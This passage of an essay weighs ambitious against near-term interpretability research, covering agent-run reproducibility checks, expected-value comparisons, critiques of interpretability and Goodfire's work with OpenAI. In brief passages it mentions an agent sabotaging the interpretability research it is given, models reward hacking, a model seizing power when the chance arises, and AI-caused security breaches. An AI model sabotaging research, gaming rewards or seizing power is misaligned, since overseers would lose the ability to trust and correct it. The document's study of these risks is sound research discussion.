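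Tan's group built another agent to do the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used it to re-run the code from 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure overstates the problem, since some failures had minor causes, such as a missing software package, and one failure in three runs of the checker was enough to fail an item. But other failures were serious. In one project, the code that supposedly validated a result only checked whether a component appeared in a list.

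Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The checker found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. It agreed with people on over 80% of judgements, but on only about 45% when it couldn't run the code, so reading an AI-written paper is a poor substitute for repeating its experiments. Only one person reviewed each project, so there may be problems that both the reviewer and the checker missed. Tan admits that researchers don't know how to evaluate the checker.

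People can't do all the checking themselves. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average. At that rate, one person working full-time would need more than a year to review 1,000 projects, but many agents working in parallel could produce that many much faster.

Researchers could also test an explanation on the network itself instead of relying on one AI's opinion of another's prose. Haklay and colleagues suggest such a test for groups of attention heads. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads could stand in for others in their own group but not for heads in other groups. For the name circuit in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. So the agent found some real structure, though less than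 the human experts did. But the test can't show what job the heads share.

All these checks are meant to catch honest mistakes or careless work. A misaligned agent might deliberately hide a problem in the model it was studying, and would have more opportunities to do so as people delegated more of the research. Tan suggests using automated interpretability as a testbed for studying this kind of sabotage.

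### Will the findings last?

An explanation of a model can also go out of date. After Epoch AI built its test for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but before it finished the write-up, their developers released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. If a team needed a year to understand a model, newer ones would be out by the time it finished.

Interpretability methods have generally carried over to new models better than particular findings have. Amodei recalls that researchers who moved from image models to language models in 2021 soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. SAEs later worked on models of many sizes, from a single layer to Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers had to train new dictionaries for new models.

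The evidence on circuits is mixed. Researchers have explained the name task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which are similar in size, and described some of the heads in the same terms. But the doubtful label on the Pythia head comes from one of those explanations, so the two circuits may be less alike than they appear. The Chinchilla findings did not fully carry over even to a new task format in the same model.

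General patterns seem to hold across a wider range of model sizes, judging by Cammarata's preliminary audits. If neurons in the largest models are as easy to name as those in smaller ones, researchers can reuse their methods, though they would still have to find out what each new model's neurons do.

New architectures could make full understanding easier or harder. The changes that made InceptionV1's neurons easier to interpret had a different purpose, so a later change could accidentally undo the benefit. If models do more of their reasoning without words, tools that read activations will become more valuable, but an attribution graph for a single token would probably be much harder to follow if the model took ten steps of such reasoning to produce that token.

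If agents could explain each new model within a few days, it would matter much less that old explanations go out of date. The agents would still need methods that work on the new architecture and a reliable way to notice when a method had stopped working.

### What follows if time is short?

Some people who expect dangerous AI within a few years conclude that only near-term work can pay off. Google DeepMind's team leans this way, although it wants some ambitious work to continue. The conclusion holds only if all of these are true:

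- Dangerous systems arrive within a few years, and nobody delays them for long.
- Full understanding takes longer than that, even with help from AI agents.
- Ambitious research produces little of use before it is complete.
- Near-term tools still work on the systems that turn out to be dangerous.

The third premise is the weakest. Amodei explicitly rejects it, arguing that the race isn't all-or-nothing because every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Anthropic's use of SAE features to steer Sonnet 4.5 supports his view, since those features came out of ambitious research. The record so far supports the second premise well, but better research agents could overturn it sooner than the others.

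The other conclusion is that people should work on foundations now so that AI agents can complete the work. For this to succeed, agents have to become good researchers before AI becomes too dangerous to rely on, developers have to spend enough of the agents' time on interpretability, and people have to be able to tell good results from bad ones.

Whether full understanding arrives in time depends heavily on how much agents speed up the research. Suppose it would take people another 20 years and dangerous systems arrive in four. If agents make the research ten times faster in the last of those four years, the field completes only 3 + 10 = 13 years' worth of work. A speedup of 20 times would bring the total to 23 years' worth, which is enough. Nobody can predict the speedup well, and the results from 2025 and 2026 don't settle it.

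The same calculation raises a problem for people doing preparatory research now. At ten times human speed, agents could repeat three years of human research in less than four months. The argument for preparing therefore holds only for work that agents couldn't quickly do themselves, or that people need in order to trust them. Explaining one more circuit by hand probably doesn't qualify. Better tests do, because an agent can exploit a weak test without anyone noticing. Networks with known answers, like those Khan and colleagues used, would also help, as would ARC's AlgZoo, where anyone can easily check an agent's deductions.

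## How should effort be divided between the two strategies?

People who leave AI agents the work that agents can do quickly still have to choose between ambitious and near-term projects. A researcher planning the next year, or a funder with a million dollars to spend, needs to know which strategy would gain more from a little extra effort, given how much other people are already doing. They don't need to decide which strategy is better overall.

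### The value of one more researcher

For ambitious work, the gain from extra effort is roughly

added chance of success × chance that success comes in time × value of success

The value of near-term work is the direct reduction in risk expected from it. To compare the two strategies on one scale, let 100 be the value of fully understanding advanced AI systems in time to make them safer.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one more researcher-year raises the ambitious programme's chance of ever succeeding by 0.1 percentage points, success has a 30% chance of coming in time, and timely success is worth 100 units. That researcher-year is then worth 0.001 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.03 units. If a year of near-term work is worth 0.02 units, the ambitious programme is the better choice. The two are equal if the chance of success coming in time falls to 20%. If a researcher-year costs $500,000 including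 computing, the funder's $1 million pays for two, worth 0.06 units in total if spent on the ambitious programme or 0.04 if spent on near-term work.

Arguments about timelines concern only one of these numbers. The added chance of success matters just as much, and people know even less about it. This table gives the value of an ambitious researcher-year, to compare with 0.02 for near-term work:

| Added chance of success | 10% chance of arriving in time | 20% | 30% | 50% |
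|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 points | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 points | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The size of the field gives a rough check on the figure of 0.1 percentage points per researcher-year. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on breaking models into circuits. If 150 people each added 0.1 points a year, the chance of success would rise from 0 to 100% in under seven years. Hardly anyone believes that, so 0.1 is probably too high for a typical researcher. If ten more years of their work raised the chance of success by 15 points, the average would be 0.01 points per researcher-year, and each researcher-year would be worth only 0.003 points.

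The near-term figure needs the same check. *Other interpretability*, from the same survey, estimates that a mixed group, which includes pragmatic work, has 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. At 0.02 per researcher-year, 45 people would produce 9 points of value in ten years, almost a tenth of what full understanding would be worth. For someone who expects only 1 point, the figure would be about 0.002, which makes the two strategies roughly equal again.

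The formula doesn't determine how to divide effort, but it shows what each side has to believe. Someone who prefers near-term work must expect its tools to add up to a substantial improvement over what black-box methods would have achieved anyway.

The survey's categories don't match the two strategies exactly. Its list of reverse-engineering papers includes Anthropic's work on auditing agents, which is near-term, and the other group contains methods borrowed from physics. Most of the listed papers date from 2025, so the estimates probably predate Anthropic's change in priorities.

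### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, ambitious research has no value unless it succeeds completely and in time. But that research has already produced SAEs, which Anthropic used in its steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If such by-products were worth 0.01 per researcher-year, the break-even chance of arriving in time in the original example would fall from 20% to 10%.

Near-term projects also show which tools fail on real models, and an alarming discovery could lead a developer to delay a release, which would give ambitious research more time.

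Both kinds of work also have diminishing returns. Suppose each strategy has 100 researchers, and doubling the number on either one would halve the value of adding another. If the next ambitious researcher is worth 0.03 and the next near-term researcher 0.02, moving 20 people to ambitious work makes both worth 0.025, and there is no reason to move more. If the chance that ambitious work arrives in time is only 10%, the best division is about 67 ambitious researchers to 133 near-term ones. People who disagree a lot about timelines can therefore agree that the field should do some of each. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also wants a mixture.

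If each laboratory divides its effort without considering what the others are doing, all of them could reasonably choose near-term work and leave the field with too little work on full understanding. After Gao published the case for full understanding, one commenter was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, provided that both kept publishing. Anthropic's team has since moved towards near-term work as well, which makes Gao's group at OpenAI more valuable to the field than it was a year ago.

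An extra researcher can also change when success comes. Suppose the ambitious programme has a 10% chance of succeeding eventually. Raising the chance that this success comes in time from 30% to 30.1% adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.01 to the estimate, a third of its original value. If a discovery also helped developers build dangerous systems sooner, and so lowered that chance to 29.9%, it would subtract 0.01.

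### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

The money could be better spent outside interpretability than on either strategy. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reviews Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejects most of them. Segerie accepts that some people should work on interpretability, but argues that many interpretability researchers could do more good elsewhere.

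Charbel-Raphaël's most general objection to interpretability is that other methods would work better for almost anything people want to do with it. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, the discovery would most likely have come from ordinary prompting. Later events partly support him. Anthropic relied mainly on black-box experiments to investigate its 2026 security incidents, but the steering of Sonnet 4.5 and the use of probes as monitors that need little compute are exceptions. The objection is a good reason to count only what a white-box tool adds to other methods, without assuming that it adds nothing.

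Another objection is that full understanding might be worth much less than its supporters think. Physicists understand nuclear weapons completely, and the weapons are still dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël lists ways that AI could cause a catastrophe without deceiving anyone, such as companies competing to automate more and more of the economy. If full understanding is worth 30 instead of 100, the value of an ambitious researcher-year in the original example falls from 0.03 to 0.009, well below that of a near-term one.

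The essay also borrows an argument from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about models that have no deceptive thoughts to find. A factory-cleaning robot needn't have a plan for waking up in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power needn't have a plan for one, but it might still seize power if the chance came. This is a bigger problem for near-term detectors than for the ambitious programme, because a probe looks for something already active, while a researcher who fully understood the model could work out how it would decide in a new situation.

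Charbel-Raphaël would rather see people create tests for dangerous capabilities, do the technical work that regulators need, demonstrate risks to the public and build a consensus for slowing down. For catching deception, the essay recommends keeping models' reasoning in plain English so that people can monitor it. This alternative looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported models whose written reasoning may reveal less.

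### The replies

Some of the essay's best evidence is about junior researchers. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as other AI safety hackathons. Charbel-Raphaël thought newcomers chose the field because they enjoyed it and could use their mathematics, without asking what it was for. Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with the rest of the essay, agreed on this point that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

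Ngo mainly objects, as did the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin, that nobody can predict the uses of basic research. Ngo would look for deep problems where experiments give quick feedback, and considers interpretability the clearest way to get a principled understanding of deep learning. Charbel-Raphaël replied that this argument "proves too much", because it would justify almost any research. Ngo's test does exclude some research, since many problems are neither deep nor quick to give feedback, but a funder can't use it to work out how many people interpretability needs.

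Another participant in the discussion of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* pointed out that the same money could fund direct work on a principled theory of deep learning, with interpretability used to find out where the theory fails. Existing theories of very wide networks, for instance, explain some of what trained networks do but are less able to explain how they learn features. Ngo doubted that such theories would explain much about why networks succeed in the real world. ARC's work on random networks is in some ways an attempt to combine theory and interpretability.

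Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, because otherwise simpler methods that study a model from the top down will beat it. By success, Greenblatt meant that researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. An explanation that good would let them rebuild a model as capable as one that had received 90% of the original training. For a model with a trillion parameters, Greenblatt expected the explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

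The SAE features in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment are only a modest counterexample, because a prompt pair worked about as well as the best of them. Greenblatt's standard is still useful for measuring how far the field has to go. The closest thing to a test of it is the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which reached at most 27%, and only in a small model. Greenblatt also wrote that decent results on randomly chosen parts would signal real progress. Recent work on neurons and on single weights in sparse models comes much closer to such results than anything available in 2023.

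Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that interpretability could let other safety methods do new things. For example, two AI systems debating a question could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah didn't expect to predict such uses far in advance, and preferred to keep extending what the tools could do. In 2023 Shah also liked practical tasks because a researcher who misunderstands a model will fail at them. Google DeepMind's team made a similar argument for its new strategy two years later.

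Shah also noticed that the objections would apply to nearly any attempt to build an aligned model. Charbel-Raphaël seemed to want a very long pause in AI development instead, and the essay does say that people should wait a couple of decades and then reconsider. But a pause would help ambitious interpretability more than almost any other research. In the original example, a delay that raised the chance of arriving in time from 30% to 90% would triple the value of a researcher-year spent on ambitious interpretability. Someone who thinks such a pause is achievable should spend money both on achieving it and on research that would need the extra time.

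Abram Demski read the essay while deciding whether to do more interpretability work and was mostly unpersuaded. If existing work is unimpressive, Demski wrote, "We can just do better work." A dialogue from December 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, discusses a version of this argument, which it calls industrial policy. Funders could support mechanistic interpretability as a government might subsidise a young industry that can't yet compete, hoping that it eventually will. It is usually hard to know when to stop such subsidies, so the field's strict tests of faithfulness are important to funders as well as researchers.

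### Could the research do harm?

Interpretability can help people build more capable AI, as Potts shows with examples in defense of the field's usefulness. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method to see what an image classifier responded to, and found a design that set a record. Later findings about how vision transformers store information improved those models too. A funder worried about the pace of AI should count such improvements as a drawback.

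The risk that interpretability research will advance AI capabilities seems small so far. In a later review of the 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew most of the claim that public interpretability research was too dangerous, judging that useful SAEs, for example, probably wouldn't increase capabilities very much. The risk could grow if researchers succeed, because an engineer who knows exactly how a network works can more easily improve it. It is greater for ambitious research than for work on a probe that detects one kind of misuse.

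False reassurance has already done some damage. The same review quotes the researcher Stephen Casper on a policy memo that dismissed people worried about AI safety on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had been "solved", which no serious researcher believes. A clean audit from a near-term tool can mislead people in the same way, and probably more often, since developers will use those results to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a new detector catches an extra 2% of dangerous models, but a developer sees its good results and drops a test that would have caught another 5%. The developer would then miss more dangerous models than before, even though the detector works.

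### Goodfire's bet and its work for OpenAI

Investors have bet heavily on interpretability through Goodfire. In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, the company announced a $50 million funding round that included Anthropic (*Announcing our $50M Series A*). It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

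This money supports both strategies. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, aims in the long run to design what models learn, but it also builds products for current customers. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) described probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The same month, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in one of Ai2's models to individual training examples. Ai2 publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights.

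OpenAI wanted to buy Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good another way.

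OpenAI and Goodfire agreed to work together instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its software to monitor and debug training runs. According to OpenAI's text, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings during the work.

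Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might work against their developers, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire's task is instead to help OpenAI fix problems, which is useful but gives the public less independent evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access across the whole pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

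OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire shows commercial demand for near-term tools. OpenAI turned to Goodfire after breaches it needed to explain, and the contract covers current training runs. It's harder to see who would pay for several years of work on a network too small to be useful.

The money also buys less new research than the sums suggest. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as professors on leave. When a start-up hires people who already worked on interpretability, the field gains only the work they couldn't have done in their previous jobs.

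### Which institutions can afford to wait?

An institution's comparative advantage matters as well as its patience. In another invented example, a laboratory researcher's year is worth 0.04 on ambitious work and 0.06 on near-term work, while a university researcher's year is worth 0.03 on ambitious work and 0.01 on near-term work. The laboratory researcher is better at both, but the total is highest, at 0.09, if the laboratory researcher does near-term work and the university researcher does ambitious work. If they swap, the total is 0.05.

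Near-term work relies on resources of the large laboratories that are hard to replace, including unreleased models, records of real incidents and the ability to change how a model is trained. Outsiders can study how networks compute with much less help from the laboratories. ARC's AlgZoo networks fit on any computer, and Cammarata's audits used models with public weights. Universities can also let a professor such as David Bau pursue a question for decades, though a doctoral student who has to publish every year may need results as quickly as a company does.

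Non-profit organisations suit projects that will probably fail. Christiano gave ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success in time, which few investors would accept without the prospect of an enormous profit. A donor can accept those odds if success would be valuable enough to everyone. In return, the donor can reasonably ask for intermediate results that would show if the bet was going badly. ARC's failure so far to explain its 432-parameter network is one such result.

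Governments could fund more interpretability research. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA is used to funding projects with a high chance of failure, so it could be a good funder of ambitious work. But the plan only recommends this programme, and officials who wanted quick results could spend its whole budget on monitoring tools that companies already have reasons to build. Public money would add more by paying for shared infrastructure, such as test networks whose inner workings are already known and independent checks of findings reported by AI agents.

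Some long bets still need a laboratory's resources. For example, few universities could pay for the computing power that a large sparse model needs. Potts argues more broadly that people who would rather wait to see whether interpretability succeeds should hope that someone else is willing to work on it now. A laboratory that keeps even a small team for ambitious work will also have people who can recognise a promising method from outside and try it on the models that matter most.
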